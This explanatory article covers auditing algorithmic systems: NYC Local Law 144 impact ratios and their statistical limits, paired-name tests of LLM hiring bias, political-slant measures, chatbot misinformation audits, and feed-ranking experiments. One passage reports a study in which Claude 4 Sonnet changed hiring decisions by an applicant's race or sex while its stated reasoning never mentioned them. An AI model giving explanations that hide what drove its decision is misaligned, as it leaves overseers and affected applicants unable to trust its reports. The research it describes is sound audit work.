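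The audit should use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. Employers who use the same tool may pool their records. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rule defines only as data that is not historical.

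The rule leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the city has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data. Employers can pool their records even if they were filling different kinds of jobs.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on any result. US enforcement agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the law doesn't adopt it. It allows an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 to keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

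### How much one ratio can show

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 120 men. The selection rates are 40% and 50%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

With so few applicants, the ratio is imprecise. The usual method works with its natural logarithm, whose standard error is √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/60 − 1/120), or 0.153. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 1.08 for the ratio. The records are therefore compatible with a tool that selects women at little more than half the rate of men and with one that slightly favours women, so the verdict depends on which side has the burden of proof.

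An auditor who wants to distinguish true rates of 40% and 50% needs many more applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false positive, she needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

people in each group. For rates of 4% and 5%, which have the same impact ratio, she needs about 6,700. Many employers with popular vacancies select only a few percent of applicants, so a ratio of 0.80 may be very weak evidence even when it comes from thousands of records.

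The problem is worst for small groups. In the rule's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio is 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided she justifies this and still reports the group's size and selection rate. Native American applicants of both sexes together make up 1.6% of the example, so she could omit theirs. This avoids publishing a nearly meaningless number, but the people in the smallest groups then get no protection from the audit. Pooling several years of records would help them more.

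### When applicants' sex or race is missing

The city forbids the use of inferred data, such as a guess at someone's race from their surname and address, so the impact ratio covers only applicants who stated their sex and race. The ban prevents errors from such guesses, which are often wrong, but the ratio may still mislead if the applicants it leaves out were selected at different rates.

Suppose that 80 more people applied to the employer in the example without stating their sex, and that the tool selected 30 of them. If half of the 80 were women, and the tool selected 10 of the women and 20 of the men, the true impact ratio is 0.71, not 0.80. If all 30 selected were men and all 50 rejected were women, the ratio is 0.44. If all 30 selected were women and all 50 rejected were men, women's selection rate is 1.53 times men's. These two extremes are unlikely, but the records don't show how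 far the true ratio is from 0.80.

The rule requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not how many of those people the tool selected. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the audits published under the law and calculated how far the missing data could move their results. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28% could have been if the people with missing data had the same mix of groups as those who answered. They recommend that auditors publish such bounds, along with the selection rate for people of unknown sex or race, which would narrow the bounds.

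Inferred data could also be useful if the auditor kept it separate from the main result and stated its error rate. An employer that collects no demographic data can rely on an audit that uses test data, so the law gives employers little reason to ask applicants about their sex and race.

### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio covers only the people who applied. If a job advertisement discourages most women from applying, the tool may still select female and male applicants at the same rate. The city's guidance also exempts tools that search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply, although these tools affect who applies.

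The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool's scores predict performance. A tool that selected people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless to the employer, and a fair test of a skill the job requires might have a ratio below 0.8. One comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with any difference between groups. The objection is sound, but a low ratio is still a good reason to ask the employer for evidence that the scores predict performance and that no equally good test would produce a smaller difference between groups. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* goes further and treats checks on the employer's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous calculation.

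Pooling can hide a disparity that every employer has. In this invented example, both employers select women at 70% of the rate of men:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 60 of 600 (10%) | 28 of 400 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 238 of 1,000 (24%) | 0.92 |

The pooled ratio looks much better because more of the women applied to the employer that selects more people. Pooling different kinds of job can have the same effect. An auditor can avoid the problem by calculating a ratio for each employer and job before combining them.

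Another weakness of the method for scoring tools is that employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores. If all 20 are men but half of each sex scored above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00 even though no woman gets an interview. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that the measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. The simplest remedy is to calculate selection rates at the employer's actual cutoff.

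### Searching every subgroup

A tool can select men and women at equal rates, and Black and White applicants at equal rates, while disadvantaging some combination of sex and race. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. A tool that selects 60% of Black men and White women, and 40% of Black women and White men, selects half of each sex and half of each race. An audit under Local Law 144 would reveal this disparity because the law requires figures for combinations of sex and race. The law doesn't cover age or disability, so the required figures wouldn't show a disparity against older women or disabled Black men.

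Adding more characteristics quickly makes a complete search impractical. If the auditor records *k* yes-or-no characteristics, the definition of a subgroup can include "yes", "no" or either answer for each one, so there are 3ᵏ possible subgroups. Ten characteristics give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Most of these subgroups contain too few people to measure, and testing thousands of them produces many false positives unless the auditor corrects for the number of tests.

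Groups with more complicated definitions pose a more general obstacle. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues proved that checking whether a system is unfair to any subgroup in a rich collection is as hard as a general learning problem that is intractable in the worst case. They also found that standard machine-learning methods can often detect unfairly treated subgroups in practice. An auditor can therefore report the disparities she finds, but finding none doesn't show that every subgroup is treated fairly.

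She also needs to limit what counts as a subgroup. Otherwise she could always define one as exactly the people the tool rejected, and its selection rate would be zero. A sensible approach is to choose the groups in advance from legally protected characteristics, then test others and label those results as exploratory.

### What the published New York audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits, carried out by eleven firms, in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had selected a group of non-White applicants, or given them high scores, at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

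An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, at least one will be below 0.8 56% of the time. Many low ratios could therefore be due to chance in small groups, so the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate.

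The data behind the ratios were often poor. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several audits the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. About 16% of the reports used test data. Two of these provide no evidence of how the tool treats real applicants, because in one the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in the other the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

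Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, probably because the employers used the same pooled data. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the audit. The job was not specified in 62% of the audits.

Auditors did not even calculate impact ratios the same way. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did, usually because the auditor had not used the group with the highest selection rate as the comparison. For two tools, which looked for plagiarism or analysed images of the applicant, "selection" was the bad outcome, so a group with a low impact ratio was better off.

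Some auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One firm declared that tools had "passed" even where data on most applicants' sex or race was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

### Paired tests

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by using invented applicants. In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice and changes only a signal of group membership, usually the name. Any consistent difference in the results must come from that signal. The method adapts the résumé experiments researchers have long run on human employers. It suits language models because an auditor can submit thousands of pairs in a day.

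In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models in this way. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

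OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, returned "yes" for only the White applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43. The model gave both applicants the same answer in the other 94% of pairs, and this agreement makes the paired test very precise. If the model returned "yes" for about half of all applicants, a comparison of two unrelated groups of the same size would have had about three times the margin of error.

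Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of these models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the older generation's bias, but they tested only one model from before 2024 and used only one prompt.

A paired test shows whether a model responds to the name on a résumé, whereas an impact ratio compares selection rates among real applicants, whose résumés also differ in other ways. Suppose a tool marks down anyone with a career break and ignores names. It would pass every paired test, but if more women than men have taken career breaks, it could still select 20% of women and 30% of men, an impact ratio of 0.67. Equally, a tool that favours male names could have a ratio of 1.00 if the women who apply are better qualified. An auditor who has to rule out both kinds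 of bias therefore needs to run paired tests and calculate the impact ratio.

Choosing how to signal an applicant's race or gender is also difficult, because names suggest social class and nationality too. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used several signals at once, including titles, pronouns and typically male or female wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average.

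Part of that gap came from the adjectives. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the identity details. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and assigned role. The male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. In those four, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. A reader who saw only the main result could easily have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex.

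These salary results favour men, while most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favour women for interviews. The studies used different models and résumés, so they don't contradict each other. But an employer that uses a model to suggest salaries should not rely on an audit of interview decisions.

### How the test can change the result

Small changes to a prompt can affect an audit's result as much as the choice of output to measure. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, one model's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6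 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company description.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed this gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants, and removing diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. The explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

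Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. The models rated people from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap between Black and White applicants in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 0.2, which includes zero.

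This result doesn't show that newer models no longer have the problem that Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. Two rewordings of the instructions made no detectable difference in hiring, but neither added details about an employer.

They did find that models favoured whoever came first in a list, by 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This effect was at least as large as any difference between groups in the same rankings, although there was not enough data to show that it was reliably larger. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* reports a similar preference for the first of two CVs. If an auditor always lists the man first, she will mistake this preference for bias in favour of men, so she should reverse the order in half of the tests.

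Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly published a false finding that one reworded prompt lowered Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. In that part of the test, the two groups had been assigned different sets of applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01 points.

Two further checks help show whether a result is real. An auditor can plant a disparity of known size and see whether her method recovers it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 places in patient rankings, they measured 0.48. They could not reliably detect planted gaps of 0.10 or less, so their test could have missed real gaps of that size. The auditor can also make changes unrelated to group membership. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models for ranking applicants could react as strongly to such changes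 as to demographic ones. Such a model is unreliable for everyone, which is a different fault from bias and needs a different remedy.

Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes hiring experiments in which disparities persisted across prompts, whereas other researchers have found that results depend heavily on the prompt. The paper suggests that the disparities come from how developers trained the models, but it still recommends a separate audit for each use. For a hiring tool, that means testing it with the employer's own instructions and job descriptions, and checking the kind of output the employer acts on.

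### Political slant

People also accuse language models of political bias, which has no agreed measure equivalent to a selection rate. The measures in use reflect different ideas of neutrality.

One approach is to give a model an opinion survey. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models matched the groups poorly, and some models trained on human feedback leaned left. This method treats a representative spread of opinion as the ideal, which is debatable, because most people don't want a chatbot to express the average American's view on abortion. The answers may also depend on the survey's format. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) showed that models answered a popular political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely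 instead of choosing from a list, and that rewording the questions also changed their answers.

Paired tests are closer to how people use chatbots. An auditor might ask for an essay in favour of a Republican health policy and one in favour of a Democratic policy, then compare the quality of the essays. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides even-handedly in 94% of them. The grader was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might share any bias it was supposed to detect.

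OpenAI estimated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The estimate isn't comparable to Anthropic's figure because it covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which isn't about politics. A model could be biased in a large share of its political answers and still have a very low rate overall.

Auditors can also ask the public whether a model's answers seem slanted. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. These judgments are good evidence of whether the public trusts a model to be neutral, but weaker evidence of whether its answers are fair, since a reader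 may see an accurate answer as slanted if it contradicts their beliefs.

These definitions conflict most clearly on questions of fact. Suppose one party's supporters tend to believe a false claim about vaccines. A model that gives equal support to both sides will misinform people, and a model that corrects the claim will fail a strict test of equal treatment. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are both "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A supplier might be unable to satisfy both principles on a question like this. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that complete neutrality is unattainable, and propose ways to approximate it.

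An auditor can still test narrower requirements. She could check that a model refuses requests from both sides equally often, that it doesn't volunteer political opinions, and that its factual claims are equally accurate whichever side they favour. To check accuracy, she has to establish which claims are true.

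## Auditing for misinformation

To check whether a chatbot's factual claims are accurate, an auditor needs a reliable way to tell true claims from false ones. She also needs to decide which problem to audit for, because people use "misinformation" to mean at least four different problems, and each calls for different inputs.

| Audit objective | What the auditor measures | Least input |
|---|---|---|
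| The model's answers are accurate | Share of answers to ordinary questions that contain a false claim | Black-box access, a representative sample of questions, correct answers as of a stated date |
| The model doesn't repeat known false claims | Share of questions about circulating falsehoods that draw a repetition | Black-box access, a list of false claims with fact checks |
| The model doesn't write persuasive falsehoods on request | Share of such requests it fulfils, and how many readers the text convinces | Black-box access, a set of requests, volunteers to read the results |
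| A ranking system doesn't spread false content | How much more false content users see than they would under another ranking | Records of what users saw, and a comparison group |

A good result on one objective doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A chatbot might answer 99% of everyday questions correctly and still write a convincing fake news report for anyone who asks. Such requests resemble other requests for harmful help, but a false article does little damage unless people believe it, so the auditor needs to test whether readers do. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

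### Choosing the questions

An accuracy audit should use questions like those people really ask. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, took 30 questions from their audiences' searches, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used 3,135 questions on political topics. About half came from places such as Reddit, and experts or AI models wrote the rest to cover rare or difficult cases. This mixture is good for finding weaknesses, but the average score isn't the error rate that users experience. An auditor would need deployment logs to estimate that rate.

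The format of the questions also matters. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news, in six languages. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. When the chatbots were later given one day's questions both ways, their average accuracy was 87% with the answer options and about 71% without them. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure better reflects ordinary use.

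People also make mistakes in their questions. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of their test questions, for example by attributing a figure from the Center for Progressive Reform to the Heritage Foundation. Four chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on normal questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones. Each chatbot answered only 100 altered questions, all in English and all written to mislead, so the scores are evidence of a weakness but don't measure how often users run into it.

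The ranking on these questions depends on whether success means noticing false details or choosing the right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed more of the false details than Grok 4 (78% versus 59%) but chose the right answer less often (46% versus 70%). If the objective is to avoid misleading people, warning them that the question contains a mistake arguably matters more than choosing the correct answer from a list.

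### Fixing the correct answers at a date

In late May 2025, ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster that Pope Francis was the current head of the Catholic Church, although he had died in April. The same answer would have been correct in March, so the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) told its journalists to judge every answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it. An auditor should record that date and keep copies of the evidence, because web pages change too.

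Testing on a single day can mislead. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and that several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims both before and after its fact checks appeared.

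The auditor also has to choose a source for the correct answer. Suzgun and colleagues used the BBC article behind each question. One article in Hindi put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language maritime reports put it at 10–12%. The study marked a chatbot wrong for giving the second figure, although the chatbot had reported its source faithfully and the two figures may have described different things. A third of all errors in the study came from sources that covered the right topic but gave different details, so the study's error rate doesn't measure how often chatbots made false statements.

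*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) reports that the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in AI summaries. This figure measures agreement with the source, which differs from accuracy because the article may be wrong and an unsupported sentence may still be true.

### Rating answers and checking agreement

Raters can judge whole answers or the separate claims within them. If 2% of a chatbot's claims are false and its errors are independent, 18% of answers with 10 claims will contain at least one false claim, as will 33% of answers with 20 claims. A chatbot that gives longer answers therefore looks worse when the auditor counts answers rather than claims. Wilde and colleagues found that 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims were false, compared with 3.6% of Grok 4.3's. But 43% of Grok's answers contained a false claim, compared with 41% of Claude's,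 because Grok made more claims per answer. An audit report should give both figures.

Two or more people should rate some of the same answers independently, so that the auditor can see whether her instructions produce consistent ratings. A common measure of consistency is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. For example, if two raters each call 20% of claims false, they would be expected to disagree on 32% of claims by chance. If they actually disagree on 16%, alpha is 0.5.

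When Wilde and colleagues asked experts with fact-checking experience whether claims were true, the experts' agreement (alpha) was only 0.39. Other experts reached 0.72 when judging whether an answer was politically neutral, which most people would expect to be harder. The fact-checkers mostly agreed about the evidence but differed over how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Nobody has counted these states, so a rater has to decide how much evidence "most" requires.

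Raters agree more easily when they have an answer key. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models grade free-text answers against the correct ones, and all three gave the same verdict on 95% of them. The models can share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Suzgun and colleagues plan to have people check a sample.

### What the broadcasters found

In the EBU study, one of the largest international studies of its kind, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

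| Significant issue | All answers | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |

News reports usually cited the 45% figure, but the 20% figure is the one that measures accuracy problems. The rate of accuracy problems varied little between assistants, from 18% to 22%. Gemini had a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers, mainly because 72% had a sourcing problem, such as a claim with no link to support it.

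The broadcasters' results varied widely, and the EBU acknowledges that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably contributed. Local managers checked every significant issue, but the study gives no measure of agreement between raters. The test also differed from normal use, because each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the block. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want regulators to act on how assistants use their journalism.

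The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Among the answers it assessed, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests, although the first had used the paid versions of some assistants. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026.

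Those figures are for models that are now well out of date. In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues tested newer ones with web search switched on and found at least one false claim in 9% of answers from GPT-5.5, 25% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 43% from Grok 4.3. These ratings were made by an AI judge, which has its own problems. The questions and criteria also differ from the EBU's, so we can't tell from the two studies whether chatbots have improved.

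### Trackers of known falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and sells data on false claims, regularly tests how chatbots respond to falsehoods circulating online. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The test covers only 10 claims, all of which NewsGuard chose because they were false, so the result is not the overall chance of getting a false answer from a chatbot.

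The figure also combines two objectives. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts ask about each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as a "malign actor" who wants help spreading it. If the chatbots never repeated the claims to neutral users, repeated them 10% of the time to users who believed them, and wrote what the malign actor wanted 75% of the time, the average would be 28%. It would also be 28% if each of these rates were 28%, which would be much worse for ordinary people.

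NewsGuard defends the hostile prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, saying they reflect how some people really use chatbots. That is true, and the prompts are worth testing, but NewsGuard should publish a separate result for each kind of prompt. It also withholds individual chatbots' scores because, it says, the problem affects the whole industry. This makes it hard for a reader to choose a chatbot or for a company to dispute its result.

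A test in July 2026 addressed only the second objective. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard wrote about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. On average, the six chatbots tested debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

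The remaining quarter includes answers that many people would not call false. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR reasonably counted this as a failure, since many readers would have stopped before then. Google objected that many of the failed answers gave useful context and that such questions are rare. The rarity of the questions is a fair objection to using the result as an overall accuracy rate, but NPR didn't use it that way.

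NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison most chatbot audits omit. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Search results left a falsehood completely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries shown above the results.

### Correcting for the rater's mistakes

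When most answers are true, even a fairly careful rater can greatly inflate the reported error rate by flagging true answers as false. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50, or 5%, are false. A rater who catches 80% of the false answers but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones will flag 40 false answers and 95 true ones. The audit will then report an error rate of 13.5%, although only about 30% of the flagged answers are false.

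An auditor who knows the rater's error rates can undo this. Let *p* be the true share of false answers, *s* the share of false answers that the rater catches, and *f* the share of true answers that he wrongly flags. The share he flags, *q*, is

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In the example, *p* = (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

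The result depends heavily on *f*. If the auditor guesses that the rater wrongly flags 5% of true answers, the formula gives 11.3%. If she guesses 13%, it gives 0.7%. If she guesses more than 13.5%, the result is negative. A wrong guess about *s* matters less here, because values from 60% to 95% give results between 7% and 4%.

She can estimate *f* by giving the rater answers already known to be true, but she needs a lot of them. If she uses 200 and he flags 20, the uncertainty in the 10% estimate can shift the corrected error rate by nearly 6 points in either direction. The 5% could then easily be zero or 10%, even before she accounts for the limited number of chatbot answers.

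The correction also fails if the rater's mistakes vary by topic. Suppose he wrongly flags 4% of true answers about health and 16% of true answers about politics, and 5% of the chatbot's answers on each topic are false. He will flag 7.8% of the health answers and 19.2% of the political ones. Using his average false-flag rate of 10%, the formula gives −3.1% for health and 13.1% for politics. The auditor would conclude that the chatbot is much less reliable on politics, although only the rater's accuracy differs between the topics. An equal mix of the two topics would still give the correct 5% overall, but a set with 80% political questions would give 9.9%.

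In *NewsBench*, Wilde and colleagues published accuracy figures for their AI judge, which imply that on the test set it caught about 77% of false claims and wrongly flagged about 27% of true ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 27% of any set of claims. Yet in the main benchmark it flagged between 0.85% and 4.3%, depending on the model, so correcting for those error rates would give negative rates of false claims, which is impossible. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's results, probably because the test claims were much harder than typical ones.

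The experts' labels weren't fully reliable either. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had flagged and the experts had passed. In 60% of these cases, they found that the judge was right or that the claim was ambiguous.

It is safer to treat the rater's flags as a first screening and have experts recheck every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones on each topic. This avoids relying on error rates from another set of answers, but it works only if the experts can agree on what is false.

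### Attributing false content to a ranking system

The way a social media feed ranks posts affects how many people see the false claims that users post. To show that the ranking is responsible, an auditor has to compare what users saw with what they would have seen under a different ranking. Counting the false posts in people's feeds isn't enough, because users also choose whom to follow and what to click. Finding an incentive in the design, such as the extra weight that Facebook once gave to angry reactions, isn't enough either.

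One method uses automated test accounts, called sock puppets. The auditor creates several accounts, has each follow a script, and records what the platform recommends. If two accounts differ only in the videos they have watched, the auditor can attribute a consistent difference in their recommendations to the algorithm's response to those videos. But the scripted accounts may not behave like any real person, and platforms often ban fake accounts.

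Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues made the scripts more realistic in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their bots first replayed a real person's viewing history. One bot then kept watching what that person had watched, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, which suggests that people's own choices accounted for much of what they watched. The study measured partisanship, not falsehood, but the same design would work for false content if the auditor could label it.

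Auditors can also use data donated by users, who either install a browser extension that records what they see or share records they download from the platform. These data show what real people encounter. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used an extension to study visits to extremist YouTube channels, and found that most visits came from a small group of people who already held resentful views and often subscribed to such channels. Auditors can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of users' choices with donated records alone, and people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't.

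The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the platform randomly assigns users to different rankings. The groups are alike on average beforehand, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the ranking. But outsiders depend on the platform to run the experiment and to report accurately what it did.

### The Facebook election study

Before the 2020 US election, Meta let a team of academics design experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported one of them in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months from late September, some users got a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook.

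The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook. It also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, from a low base. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarization or knowledge. Many readers took the study as evidence that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues challenged that reading in 2024. After the election, while the experiment was still running, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using a separate dataset of links shared on Facebook, the researchers estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter. For part of the experiment, the control group's feed therefore contained less content from untrustworthy sources than usual, and the original paper had not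 made this clear.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was running at the time, and that they had warned that the results might differ at another time. Random assignment makes the comparison valid for those three months, but it can't show how the ordinary algorithm would have performed. If the emergency measures had removed a quarter of the untrustworthy content from the algorithmic feed for the whole three months, and none from the chronological one, the chronological feed would still have had about a quarter more than the ordinary algorithmic feed, which is a smaller difference than the study measured but in the same direction.

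An auditor who relies on a platform's experiment should therefore ask for a dated log of every ranking change, and for results before and after each one. The experiment also changed the feeds of only a few users. If everyone's feed changed, publishers would probably change what they post.

### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers can now run some feed experiments themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did so on X during the 2024 US election campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). They recruited 1,256 people to install a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts up or down the feed. Over ten days, seeing less of this content made people feel about 2 points warmer toward the other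 party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about 2 points colder.

This shows that the order of posts can affect attitudes, at least for a short time. It doesn't show how the effects of X's own algorithm compare with another's, because the researchers imposed their own ranking on top of it. They also studied hostility rather than false claims.

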